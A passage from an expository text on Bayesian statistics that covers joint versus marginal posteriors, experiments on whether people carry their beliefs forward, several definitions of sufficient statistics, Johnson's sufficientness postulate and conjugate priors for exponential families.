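An A_p density also concerns one proposition at a time. A reasoner who keeps a separate density for each of several unknowns loses whatever she knows about how they are related.

The smallest example has two unknown bits, θ and η, each independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The first observation shows that the bits are equal, and the second shows that η is 1. The joint posterior is the distribution over all four combinations.

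| Learned so far | θ=0, η=0 | θ=0, η=1 | θ=1, η=0 | θ=1, η=1 | Probability that θ=1 | Probability that η=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the bits are equal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| η is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are the marginal distributions, which describe each bit on its own. The first observation rules out half the possibilities but leaves both marginals at 1/2, so a reasoner who kept only the marginals would have the same notes as before the observation. If she then learned that η is 1, she would leave her marginal for θ at 1/2, although the evidence now determines θ.

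If she learned the same two facts in the opposite order, she would get the right answer. She would first record that η is 1, then infer that θ is also 1 when she learned that the bits are equal. Keeping only the marginals therefore loses order independence as well as batch equivalence.

Bayes' rule still holds here, and the parameter it applies to is the pair (θ, η). The two observations are independent given the pair, but not given θ alone. If θ is 1, the probability that η is 1 is 1/2 before she learns that the bits are equal and 1 afterwards. The proof that the old posterior can replace the old data therefore doesn't apply to a posterior for θ alone.

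The same thing happens with ordinary measurements. Suppose a shopkeeper expects a parcel to weigh 10 kg, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Her scale may be off by a fixed amount, which she expects to be zero, also with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The weight and the scale's error are independent and normally distributed, and the scale has no other error. With the parcel on it, the scale reads 12 kg. She can't tell whether the extra 2 kg comes from the parcel or the scale, so she attributes half to each and estimates 11 kg for the parcel and 1 kg for the scale's error. Then she removes the parcel, and the empty scale reads 2 kg. If she kept the joint posterior, she knows that the two quantities add up to 12 kg, so the parcel weighs exactly 10 kg. If she kept only the two separate estimates, she still thinks it weighs about 11 kg. Even if she only cares about the parcel's weight, she has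 to keep track of how it depends on the scale's error.

Storing the joint posterior over n yes-or-no unknowns generally takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while storing the marginals takes n. For 20 unknowns, that is more than a million numbers compared with 20, which is why approximations that treat the unknowns as independent are appealing.

Even the joint posterior doesn't preserve everything in the prior. In the table, learning that the bits are equal sets the probabilities of the two unequal combinations to zero. If the reasoner had started out thinking one of them four times as probable as the other, that ratio couldn't be recovered from the zeros. Skyrms points out in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* that conditionalization always loses information of this kind, and that the loss matters if the reasoner later decides the observation was a mistake and wants to undo the update.

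Skyrms considers three remedies. One, suggested by Bill Tait, is to store the old probability of every proposition alongside the new one at each step. This gives a perfect memory but takes an enormous amount of storage. Another is to leave a tiny probability on the possibilities that the evidence seemed to exclude. If this is an ordinary small number, the agent may confuse it with a real but small probability, and a few more updates will erase what it recorded. Infinitesimal numbers avoid both problems, but Skyrms says they make any practical version of the idea "a joke". The last remedy is to keep a diary of the original prior and all the evidence so far, so that the agent can calculate current probabilities from it when needed and correct a mistake by deleting an entry.

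For coin flips, a record of past observations needs to contain only the prior, the number of flips and the number of heads. A reasoner who never takes back an observation gains nothing from keeping this record, because she would reach the same future beliefs by updating her current posterior.

### Whether people carry their beliefs forward

In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) tested whether people reason from their latest belief and the newest observation, as prior sufficiency requires. Sarnoff recruited 240 people online and assigned 60 to each of four versions of the experiment. The main sample is the 180 people who made clear mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, in fewer than half of their decisions.

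The task is a version of the classic problem of drawing balls from an urn. There are two decks of ten cards, each with blue and orange cards. In the versions with weak evidence, Deck A has six blue cards and Deck B has six orange ones, so a drawn card matches its deck's majority color with probability 0.6. In the versions with strong evidence, the split is eight to two and the probability is 0.8. A spinning wheel selects a deck, and the participant sees four cards drawn from it one at a time, with replacement. After each card, she states the probability that the wheel selected each deck, under a payment rule that rewards honest answers. The cards she has seen stay on the screen, but her earlier answers do not.

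In the weak versions, each blue card multiplies the odds on Deck A by 1.5 and each orange card divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, three blue cards and one orange card, in any order, should leave her at 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. Since there are only two decks and she knows what is in them, this one number is her whole posterior. Two people who both say 69 per cent should therefore react to the next card in the same way, unlike the reasoners with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50).

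Sarnoff tests prior sufficiency by comparing each participant's answers in two tasks. After the sequences, each participant solved ten paid one-shot problems, in which Sarnoff supplied a starting probability between 50 and 95 per cent and the participant said what she would believe after a blue card and after an orange one. Suppose a participant reached 70 per cent on her own after two blue cards and then saw a third. Sarnoff compares her next answer with the one she gave for a blue card when the supplied probability was 70 per cent. The two answers should match if her updating rule, whether or not it is Bayes' rule, depends only on her current belief and the new card.

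Participants did better on order than on prior sufficiency. In the weak version that started from even odds, 14 of 47 showed order effects, as did 11 of 48 in the strong one. These people overreacted when the last card conflicted with the earlier ones. When the orange card came after three blue ones rather than earlier, their average probability for Deck A was 38 points lower in the weak version and 57 points lower in the strong one. They often ended up favouring the wrong deck, although one more blue card was enough to make them favour the right one again. The others showed almost no order effect.

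Violations of prior sufficiency were much more widespread. The table gives the average gap between the sequential answers and the matching one-shot answers, for sequences that start from even odds and contain one orange card. (Sarnoff swaps the colours in mostly orange sequences so that all of them favour Deck A.)

| Sequence | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| three cards, last one blue | 3.8 points | 4.1 points |
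| four cards, last one blue | 6.9 points | 13.6 points |
| three cards, last one orange | 1.7 points, not significant | 7.5 points, weakly significant |
| four cards, last one orange | 3.4 points, not significant | 16.4 points |

The gaps for weak evidence ending in orange are small because two groups moved in opposite directions. After three blue cards and an orange one, the majority, who showed no order effects, gave answers 13 points higher in the sequence than in the one-shot task, while the minority gave answers 19 points lower. Sarnoff puts the largest gap for the majority at about 15 points. The minority's overreaction was specific to the sequence, since they reacted much less to an orange card when they started from a supplied probability.

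The sequential answers were more extreme, but that didn't always make them worse. With strong evidence, the correct answer after three blue cards and one orange card was 94 per cent. When the last card was blue, the sequential answers averaged about 87 per cent and the matching one-shot answers about 74. With weak evidence, the sequential answers were about three points too high.

The one-shot comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone did the one-shot problems last and in a different format. Sarnoff's second test avoids this by comparing two groups who both saw sequences. One group started from even odds, saw a blue card and correctly moved to 60 per cent. The other was told at the start that Deck A had a 60 per cent chance. Both then saw the same three cards, and the first group finished 4 to 9 points higher when the evidence favoured Deck A. However, the first group includes only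 people who got the first step exactly right, which leaves out many of those who overreact. The two tests have different weaknesses, but their results agree in direction.

### What people seem to do instead

The participants seem to have looked at all the cards together. Two blue cards give the same posterior as three blue cards and one orange, because an orange card cancels a blue one. In the weak version, though, the majority's answers were 7 points higher after the four cards than after the two. Their one-shot answers hardly differed between the two cases, so their beliefs before the last card can't explain this difference. When the colours were evenly split, almost everyone said 50 per cent after either two cards or four. People may be treating a larger number of cards as stronger evidence whenever the cards favour one deck. Sarnoff calls the evidence for this suggestive and notes one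 result that doesn't fit. If people pooled all the cards, the starting probability should matter less as cards accumulate, but the gap between the two groups grew.

This is a problem for the standard model of how people update, which David Grether introduced in 1980. In that model, the new log odds are a weighted sum of the old log odds and the latest evidence. The model can produce order effects without violating prior sufficiency. If a person gives her old log odds a weight of 0.8 and the new card full weight, then with weak evidence she reaches about 54 per cent after blue, blue, orange and about 62 per cent after orange, blue, blue, when both should be 60 per cent. Sarnoff fitted several versions of the model, and none described the answers well. In 11 of 12 sequences, the basic version underestimated the frequency of the most common answer by at least ten percentage points.

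Sarnoff knows of only two earlier studies that tested prior sufficiency. Möbius and colleagues (2022) collected a series of beliefs from each participant and checked whether older beliefs helped predict the current one after accounting for the belief just before it. This test can mislead if people differ in how strongly they react to evidence, because a person's older beliefs then indicate how strongly she reacts. Sarnoff avoids this problem by using matched one-shot answers to compare each person with herself. Raymond and Wittrock (2024) asked whether people remember the signals or their own beliefs when they update. Sarnoff left the cards on the screen, so forgetting can't explain the gaps.

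Kieren and colleagues (2025) found that people overreact in the same way to a signal that breaks a streak, then return to roughly their earlier belief after the next signal. They compared people who saw different sequences. Sarnoff later showed each person the signals in several orders, and so could also find that only a minority behaves this way.

These experiments are evidence against theories which assume that people carry their beliefs forward, but not against the norm, which applies to a posterior that already reflects the evidence correctly. Many participants didn't have one. With strong evidence, a single blue card should have taken them from 50 to 80 per cent, but their average answer was 68. Someone who carries 68 per cent forward and updates perfectly from then on will never recover the missing 12 points' worth of evidence. Someone who looks back at the cards can recover it, and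 participants in this experiment could look back freely.

People seem to be aware of this. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics*, gave people a series of updating tasks and then asked whether they would rather use their own posterior or the past signals when new information arrived. Sixty-eight per cent preferred the signals, and the preference was stronger among those less confident in their posterior.

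## What makes a statistic sufficient

A statistic is any function of the data. For coin flips, the number of flips and the number of heads together are a sufficient statistic.

The term comes from R. A. Fisher. According to the lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), in 1922 he called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the parameter. This definition leaves open what counts as information. *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models* (Mariucci, 2016) quotes Halmos and Savage, who in 1949 still found "doubt and disagreement about just what a sufficient statistic is sufficient to do" among prominent statisticians.

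### Three definitions

The classical definition uses no prior. A statistic T is sufficient if, given the value of T, the distribution of the data does not depend on θ. Suppose ten flips of a coin with probability θ of heads produce seven heads. Seven heads and three tails can occur in 120 orders, each with probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Given that there were seven heads, each order therefore has probability 1/120, whatever θ is. Someone who knows only the count could pick one of the 120 orders at random as a fake record. The fake record would have the same distribution as the real one for every θ, so the real record contains no information about θ beyond the count.

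A statistic that reports only whether two coin flips included at least one head is not sufficient for θ, the probability of heads. If there was at least one head, the probability that both flips were heads is θ/(2 − θ), which is 1/3 for a fair coin and 0.82 for a coin with θ = 0.9. Because this probability depends on θ, learning whether both flips were heads would provide more evidence about θ.

The Bayesian definition requires the posterior to depend on the data only through T:

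p(θ | x) = p(θ | T(x))

A statistic is Bayes sufficient if it gives the same posterior as the full data. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (Lu and Wong, 2025) states this condition for a given prior or class of priors, and the choice matters. If a reasoner is certain that a coin is fair, every statistic is Bayes sufficient for her, even one that always takes the same value. If she thinks the coin lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, each head multiplies her odds in favour of 75 per cent by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so she needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a uniform prior, she needs more than that difference, because one head gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip is heads, while two heads and a tail give 3/5, even though the difference is 1 in both cases. To be Bayes sufficient for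 every prior on θ, the coin's probability of heads, a statistic has to determine both counts.

The predictive definition leaves θ out altogether. T is sufficient if forecasts of future observations depend on the past only through T:

p(future | past) = p(future | T(past))

"The future" here means any number of observations, because people who agree about the next flip can still disagree about sequences of flips, as the reasoners with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) priors do.

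For an infinite exchangeable sequence, the predictive and Bayesian definitions agree under any given prior. A forecast of the entire future determines a distribution over θ, because θ is the long-run frequency of heads. Conversely, a posterior over θ determines every forecast, because the flips are independent given θ.

The two definitions can disagree when observations depend on each other even given θ. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, the first is equally likely to be either, and each later day repeats the previous day's weather with probability θ. The number of days and the number of repeats are sufficient for θ. But a forecaster who keeps only these two numbers can't say how likely rain is tomorrow, because she no longer knows whether it rained today.

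### The factorization theorem

It's often awkward to work out the distribution of the data given T. The factorization theorem, named after Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, provides an easier test for models with probabilities or densities. T is sufficient in the classical sense if and only if the likelihood splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) × h(x)

The factor g can depend on θ, but it depends on the data only through T. The factor h can depend on the data in any way, but not on θ.

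Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | x) = g(T(x), θ) h(x) p(θ) ÷ ∫ g(T(x), t) h(x) p(t) dt

= g(T(x), θ) p(θ) ÷ ∫ g(T(x), t) p(t) dt

Since h(x) doesn't depend on t, it comes out of the integral and cancels. The second line depends on the data only through T, so a statistic that passes the test is also Bayes sufficient for every prior.

Every sequence of n flips with r heads has probability θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ. This expression can serve as g, with h equal to 1, so n and r are sufficient. For example, seven heads in ten flips turn a uniform prior into Beta(8, 4) and give the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads, regardless of which of the 120 possible orders occurred.

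*Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) gives an example with a less trivial h. We can illustrate its four-outcome model with a clerk who records one coin flip, using blue ink with probability 1/3 and black ink with probability 2/3, regardless of how the coin lands.

| Record | Probability | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, in blue | θ/3 | θ | 1/3 |
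| heads, in black | 2θ/3 | θ | 2/3 |
| tails, in blue | (1 − θ)/3 | 1 − θ | 1/3 |
| tails, in black | 2(1 − θ)/3 | 1 − θ | 2/3 |

The ink affects only h, so it doesn't affect the posterior. It would if the clerk knew something about the coin and used blue ink more often for biased coins.

Whether a statistic is sufficient therefore depends on the model. If the clerk from the earlier example copies a first head into the third line, the record heads, tails, heads has likelihood θ(1 − θ), while tails, heads, heads has likelihood θ²(1 − θ). Both records contain two heads in three lines, but they support different conclusions about θ. A reasoner who believed the ordinary coin model and so kept only the counts could not later tell the two records apart.

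### Minimal sufficiency

The complete data are always sufficient, so a sufficient statistic isn't necessarily shorter than the data. A reasoner who sees ten coin flips could record the full sequence, which has 1,024 possibilities. She could also record the number of heads in the first five flips and in the last five, which gives 36 possibilities, or just the total, which gives 11. All three records are sufficient, and she can compute the total from either of the others. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic.

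Under the usual test, a statistic T is minimal sufficient if it takes the same value on two data sets x and y exactly when their likelihoods are proportional, which means that p(y | θ)/p(x | θ) is the same for every θ. For two sequences of coin flips of the same length, the ratio is 1 if both have seven heads. If y has seven heads and x has six, the ratio is θ/(1 − θ), which is 1 for a fair coin and 3 for a coin with θ = 0.75, so a sufficient statistic must take different values on them.

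The factorization theorem explains why the test works. Suppose another sufficient statistic S takes the same value for two data sets x and y. The g factors are then equal, so the ratio of the likelihoods is h(y)/h(x), which doesn't depend on θ. The likelihoods are therefore proportional, so T also takes the same value for x and y. It follows that T can be computed from S.

A minimal statistic merges two records if their likelihoods are proportional, even if they are not equal. For example, it merges "heads, in blue" and "heads, in black", which have likelihoods of θ/3 and 2θ/3. Cavalcante and Patriota use this model to argue against a criterion that Johann Pfanzagl published in 1994, which checks whether the g factors are equal. The criterion allows a statistician to put the whole likelihood into g and set h to 1. The g factors then differ for all four records, so the criterion wrongly implies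 that she must keep the colour of the ink.

They also show that the test with proportional likelihoods, as several textbooks state it, is false in general for continuous data. Suppose the data are two or more independent measurements from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, for which the sum is sufficient. For each θ, set the density to zero at one data set, and choose these points so that every possible data set is the chosen point for some θ. The model stays the same, because changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability. But for any two different data sets, there is now some θ at which one has density zero and the other doesn't. No two likelihoods are proportional, so by the test nothing short of the complete data is minimal. The test can be repaired by first establishing that T is sufficient, and then comparing the likelihoods only at a countable set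 of values of θ, such as the rational numbers. The changed points for countably many values of θ have total probability zero, so they can't affect the result.

How much a minimal sufficient statistic condenses the data depends on the model. In another of Cavalcante and Patriota's examples, the statistician assumes only that her measurements are independent draws from a density symmetric around zero. The sorted absolute values are minimal sufficient, so she can discard the signs and the original order, but she still has to store n numbers for n measurements. Sufficient statistics whose size stays fixed as the data grow are mostly confined to the exponential families, a class of models that includes the coin model.

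### The posterior as a minimal statistic

The posterior is a function of the data, so it is a statistic. Lu and Wong prove that, for a given prior, it is a minimal Bayes sufficient statistic. It is sufficient because someone who knows the posterior knows what to believe about θ. It is minimal because any other Bayes sufficient statistic, by definition, determines the posterior, so two data sets with the same value of that statistic have the same posterior.

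In this precise sense, a Bayesian who carries forward only her posterior stores nothing unnecessary about θ. But the result applies to her own prior. With a uniform prior, the posterior after ten flips is Beta(r + 1, 11 − r), and r, the number of heads, can be read from it. With a prior that puts equal weight on the 75 and 25 per cent coins, seven heads and three tails lead to the same posterior as four heads in a row, with odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the 75 per cent coin. A colleague with a uniform prior could not recover the counts from those odds. She would need them, because her probability of another head is 2/3 in the first case and 5/6 in the second.

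If the prior gives positive density to every θ, the colleague can divide the posterior by the prior to recover the likelihood, up to a constant factor, and then combine it with her own prior. The likelihood function, up to a constant factor, is minimal sufficient in the classical sense, a result that Lu and Wong attribute to Fisher.

### A statistic that is sufficient only for Bayesians

Classical sufficiency and Bayes sufficiency for every prior agree for coin flips and whenever θ has finitely or countably many possible values. In the second case, we can choose a single prior that gives every value positive probability. If two data sets lead to the same posterior under this prior, dividing the posterior by the prior shows that their likelihoods are proportional.

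Blackwell and Ramamoorthi (1982), in *A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic*, show that a Bayes sufficient statistic need not be classically sufficient, although every classically sufficient statistic is Bayes sufficient. They work with Borel spaces, which include nearly all the spaces statisticians use. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) works through a version of their counterexample.

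The data are an infinite sequence of letters, each a or b, together with a label. The parameter θ is the whole probability distribution that generates the sequence, and it can be any distribution of either of two kinds. In the first kind, the probability that the nth letter is a tends to 1 as n grows, and the label is A. In the second kind, the probability that the nth letter is b tends to 1, and the label is B. The statistic is the sequence without its label.

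The label is hard to work out, however far along the sequence one looks. Suppose the letters come in blocks, each far longer than all the previous blocks combined. The kth block is all b's with probability 1/k and otherwise all a's, independently of the other blocks. The probability of a b tends to zero, so the label is A. But since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, blocks of b's keep appearing forever, and at the end of each long one nearly all the letters so far are b's. Anyone who guesses the label from the majority will keep changing her mind. Blackwell had already proved that no other rule gives the right label with probability 1 for every θ, and classical sufficiency requires such a rule.

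A Bayesian can use her prior to decide which letters to read. For distributions of the first kind, the probability of a b at position n, averaged over her prior, tends to zero. For the second kind, the same is true of an a. She can therefore choose a position where the average probability of the wrong letter is at most 1/2, a later one where it is at most 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. These bounds have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, the wrong letter appears at only finitely many of her chosen positions, and the letters she reads eventually settle on the right label. In the example with blocks, she could read one letter from each of blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

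Since she can work out the label from the sequence, learning the label would not change her posterior, so the sequence alone is Bayes sufficient. This holds for every prior, but the positions she has to read depend on the prior. Any fixed list of positions fails for some θ, such as a θ that puts a b at the kth listed position with probability 1/k, independently for each k.

Blackwell and Ramamoorthi describe the problem as one in which Bayesians can achieve zero error probabilities and classical statisticians can't. The Bayesian has an easier task, though, because her method is allowed to fail for a set of distributions to which her prior gives probability zero, while the classical statistician wants a method that works for every θ. Anyone who doubts the prior has reason to worry about those failures.

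### Keeping enough for any later decision

People often have to summarise data before they know what they will use them for. The fourth concept of sufficiency that Mariucci lists, alongside the classical and Bayesian ones, is based on decisions. In this sense, a statistic T is sufficient if, for every decision problem, someone who sees only T can do as well as someone who sees all the data.

A statistic can be good enough for one decision and not for another. For example, a reasoner might see two flips of a coin and have to guess whether it lands heads 75 or 25 per cent of the time, with equal prior probability. If either mistake means a loss of 1, her expected loss is 0.25 with the full data, and also with a statistic that records only whether there was at least one head. If wrongly choosing the 75 per cent coin means a loss of 3 and the other mistake still means a loss of 1, she should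 choose that coin only after two heads, and her expected loss with the full data is about 0.31. With the statistic alone, she can't tell two heads from one, so she should always choose the 25 per cent coin, and her expected loss is 0.5.

de Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, proves that only sufficient statistics avoid this problem. The theorem covers finite experiments, with finitely many possible data sets, parameter values and actions. A statistic preserves the lowest achievable expected loss for every later decision problem if and only if it is sufficient in the classical sense. One prior that gives every θ positive probability is enough for the test, because a change of prior has the same effect as rescaling the losses.

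If T is sufficient, the distribution of the data given T doesn't depend on θ, so someone who knows only T can draw a fake data set from that distribution. She can then apply whatever decision rule she would have used on the real data. For every θ, her actions have the same distribution as they would with the real data, so her expected loss is the same.

Conversely, if T preserves the lowest expected loss in every decision problem, it must be possible to generate fake data from T that has the same distribution as the real data for every θ. To see why, suppose this is impossible. The distributions that can be produced from T by randomising form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the real distribution lies outside it. A plane therefore separates the two, and its coefficients can be turned into a loss function for a problem in which the action is to name a data set. Someone who names the real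 data has a strictly lower expected loss than anyone who has to work from T, so T does not preserve the lowest loss in this problem.

Finally, we use relative entropy, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, to show that T is then sufficient. Processing the data can never increase relative entropy. If we can go from the data to T and back again without knowing θ, neither step can have reduced it, so the distribution of the data given T must be the same for every θ.

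As a corollary, if no two possible data sets have proportional likelihoods, any statistic T that preserves the lowest loss for every decision must give each data set a different value, so compression is impossible. If two data sets shared a value of T, sufficiency would make their likelihoods proportional. For ten flips, a reasoner can replace 1,024 sequences with 11 counts, but if she merges any two of those counts, she will do worse in some decision.

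De Heide notes that the theorem is a finite case of work from the 1950s. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one experiment is better than another for every decision problem. Bahadur (1955), in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, proved a similar equivalence for problems that meet certain structural conditions. De Heide adds a short, direct proof and states the consequence for compression explicitly.

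The requirement is also very strict, since it covers every decision and allows no loss. Lucien Le Cam's theory, which Mariucci surveys, measures how far a statistic falls short by its "deficiency", the smallest error, in the worst case over θ, with which someone can reproduce the distribution of the data from T. If the deficiency is ε and losses lie between 0 and 1, using T instead of the data raises the expected loss by at most ε in any decision problem. For the two flips and the two coins, the statistic "at least one head" has a deficiency of 3/22, or about 0.14. Its user may accept that, especially if she knows roughly which decisions she will face.

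### From predictions to a prior

So far, the summary has followed from the model. W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge philosopher, instead started with a judgement about which summary matters for prediction and derived the prior from it. Camerlenghi and Favaro (2021) date the idea to the 1920s in *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models*. Zabell (1984) writes in *Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* that it appeared in an article published in 1932, after Johnson's death.

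Suppose a reasoner draws balls from an urn with replacement, and each ball is red, blue or green. Johnson's postulate is that the probability of red on the next draw depends only on the number of red balls so far and the total number of draws, and similarly for the other colours. The statistician I. J. Good later called this the "sufficientness" postulate. It is a much stronger condition than predictive sufficiency. For any exchangeable sequence, the three counts together are enough for prediction, but the postulate requires each colour's own count, with the total number of draws, to be enough for predicting that colour.

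With exchangeability and at least three categories, the postulate determines the form of the prior. It must be a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. The theorem also requires that the reasoner gives every finite sequence positive probability and that she learns something from the draws. Her probability for category j is then

(nⱼ + αⱼ)/(n + A)

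where nⱼ is the number of times she has seen j, n is the total number of draws, the αⱼ are positive constants and A is their sum. With all three constants equal to 1, seven red balls and three blue ones give probabilities of 8/13 for red, 4/13 for blue and 1/13 for green.

*Characterising Dirichlet Priors*, by Diniz, De Bock and Van Camp, states the key step, that each probability must be linear in its own count when there are more than two categories. Two records of the same length, n, can differ in a single draw, which is red in one and blue in the other. Both have the same number of green balls, so the probability of green is the same. Any increase in the probability of red must therefore equal the decrease in the probability of blue. But the increase depends only on the number of red balls and the decrease only on the number of blue balls, and we can vary these numbers separately by changing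 the number of green balls. The increase must therefore be a constant, b(n), for every count and every colour, so the probability of colour j has the form aⱼ(n) + b(n)nⱼ.

Exchangeability requires red followed by blue to be as probable as blue followed by red, whatever the counts so far. Multiplying out the two pairs of probabilities and comparing terms shows that aⱼ(n)/b(n) has the same value, αⱼ, for every n. Since the probabilities sum to 1, b(n) is 1/(n + A), which gives the formula. A Dirichlet prior gives the same predictions, and by de Finetti's theorem no other prior does.

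With two categories, the argument fails at the first step. The number of heads and the total fix the number of tails, so the two counts can't vary separately. Every exchangeable coin therefore satisfies the postulate, so the postulate can't single out the beta priors. The argument also needs the link between sample sizes, because after a single draw, any prior that treats the colours alike satisfies the postulate. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) makes a similar point about a result for a fixed sample size, which doesn't imply a Dirichlet prior without further conditions across sample sizes.

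Rudolf Carnap later used the same postulate in his attempt to find axioms for learning from experience. According to *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability*, his axioms also included exchangeability and a requirement that seeing an outcome should make it more probable. He arrived at a "continuum of inductive methods", in which the probability of category j, out of k, is

(nⱼ + λ/k)/(n + λ)

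This is the Dirichlet rule with equal constants. The number λ, which the axioms don't determine, controls how quickly the reasoner learns. After seven red balls and three blue ones have been drawn, the probability that the next ball is red is about 0.62 if λ = 3, but only 0.425 if λ = 30.

### Whether to assume Johnson's postulate

Under the postulate, a reasoner needs to store only one count per category and can update by adding 1 to the relevant count. It also replaces a question about a prior over unknown proportions, which few people can answer directly, with a question about predictions. The postulate seems reasonable for an urn. If seven of ten balls drawn were red, it's hard to see why the colours of the other three should affect the probability that the next one is red.

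The postulate becomes less plausible when some categories resemble each other. Fortini and Petrone consider it reasonable only for categorical data, because with continuous data it wastes information. Suppose the bank sorts its losses into bands of $100 and wants to know the probability of a loss between $1,000 and $1,100. Ten losses just under $1,000 should make such a loss more probable than ten losses of about $50. Under the postulate, both records have the same effect, because neither contains a loss in that band.

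*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) reports that critics of Carnap's system also objected to its treatment of universal generalisations. A Dirichlet prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that all the balls are red, so no amount of evidence can make that hypothesis probable. With three colours and constants of 1, the probability that the next ball is red after 100 red balls in a row is 101/103. The probability that the next 100 are all red is only about 25 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the number of future draws grows.

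A reasoner can avoid this by giving some prior probability to an urn with only one colour, but she then violates the postulate. Suppose she puts half her prior on a Dirichlet distribution with constants of 1 and half on the balls all being the same colour, with each colour equally likely. After ten red balls, the odds are 22 to 1 that the urn has only one colour, so the probability that the next ball is green is 1/299. After five red balls and five blue ones, a one-colour urn is ruled out and the probability of green is 1/13. Both samples contain ten draws and no green balls, but the probability of green also depends on whether she has seen more than one colour.

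The postulate also has less obvious consequences. Paris, in *An Observation on Carnap's Continuum and Stochastic Independencies*, compares it with a weaker principle of symmetry between categories and finds that it brings in new and "somewhat inexplicable" identities and independencies. A well-known property of Dirichlet priors suggests how much the postulate assumes. The proportion of red balls in an urn is independent of how the other balls divide between blue and green. This may be acceptable for an urn, but in a three-party election it means that a pollster who learns one party's exact share of the vote learns nothing about how the remaining votes divide between the other two, even if one of them competes with the first party for the same voters.

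Finally, Johnson assumed that the reasoner knows all the categories in advance, but a biologist who catches insects in a new forest doesn't have a list of species. Zabell (1991) argues that in such cases the right objects to study are exchangeable random partitions, which record only which observations belong to the same kind. *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023) uses one version of the postulate for this problem, in which the probability of seeing a known species again depends on how often it has already appeared, and the probability of discovering a new one depends only on the sample size. The biologist would then give a new species the same probability after catching 100 insects of one species as after catching 100 insects of 100 different species.

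## When a summary of fixed size is enough

If observations are independent given θ, a reasoner can discard past data and keep only her latest posterior. But a posterior is a whole distribution, and describing it exactly can take as many numbers as the data did. The bank needed only two numbers after 200 loans, 28 and 179, and it would still need only two after 200,000. Its coin model belongs to a class called the exponential families, and summaries of fixed size are rare outside that class.

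### Exponential families

A model is an exponential family if its probabilities or densities have the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ)·t(x) − A(θ))

Here t(x) is a number, or a short list of numbers, calculated from the observation x, and η(θ) is a list of the same length calculated from the parameter θ. The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. A(θ) makes the total probability 1, and h(x) doesn't involve θ.

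For a coin flip, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The probability of x is θˣ(1 − θ)¹⁻ˣ, which equals exp(x log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(1 − θ)). So t(x) is x, η(θ) is the log odds of heads, A(θ) is −log(1 − θ) and h(x) is 1.

When we multiply the probabilities of n independent observations, the exponents add:

p(x₁…xₙ | θ) = h(x₁)…h(xₙ) × exp(η(θ)·[t(x₁) + … + t(xₙ)] − nA(θ))

By the factorization theorem, the sum of the t(x) values and the count n are sufficient. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, gives the example of a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown. In that case t(x) is the pair (x, x²), so a statistician only has to store the sum of the measurements, the sum of their squares and n, no matter how many measurements there are.

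"Fixed size" means that the summary always contains the same number of values. Those values get longer as data accumulate, but only slowly. After a million coin flips, storing the count of heads takes about 20 bits, while storing the full sequence takes a million.

### The conjugate prior and its update

We can build a prior for any exponential family out of the same pieces:

prior density ∝ exp(η(θ)·τ − νA(θ))

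where τ has as many entries as t(x), and ν is a single number. An observation x multiplies this by exp(η(θ)·t(x) − A(θ)), leaving out the factor h(x). The posterior therefore has the same form, with τ + t(x) in place of τ and ν + 1 in place of ν. This makes the prior conjugate. Sequential and batch updating agree because it makes no difference whether one adds several numbers in turn or all at once.

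Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, describe the same prior by a prior sample size n₀ and a prior guess x₀ at the average observation. After n observations with average x̄, the sample size becomes n₀ + n and the guess becomes

(n₀x₀ + nx̄)/(n₀ + n)

The bank's Beta(2, 5) prior has n₀ = 7 and x₀ = 2/7, as if the bank had seen seven loans and two of them had defaulted. After 200 loans with a default rate of 13 per cent, the formula gives (2 + 26)/207, the same 13.5 per cent as before. Diaconis and Ylvisaker also show that the prior's total probability is finite, as it must be, whenever n₀ is positive and x₀ lies strictly inside the range of possible averages, which is 0 to 1 for a default rate.

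Measurements with normal errors work the same way. Suppose a reasoner measures an unknown quantity θ with an instrument whose errors have variance 1. Her prior is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood of a reading x is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2). Expanding the square and dropping the factor without θ leaves exp(xθ − θ²/2), so t(x) = x and A(θ) = θ²/2. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ²/2), so τ starts at 0 and ν at 1. In general, a density proportional to exp(τθ − νθ²/2) is normal with mean τ/ν and variance 1/ν.

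| Reading | τ | ν | Beliefs about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 1 | N(0, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | N(1, 1/2) |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | N(2, 1/3) |

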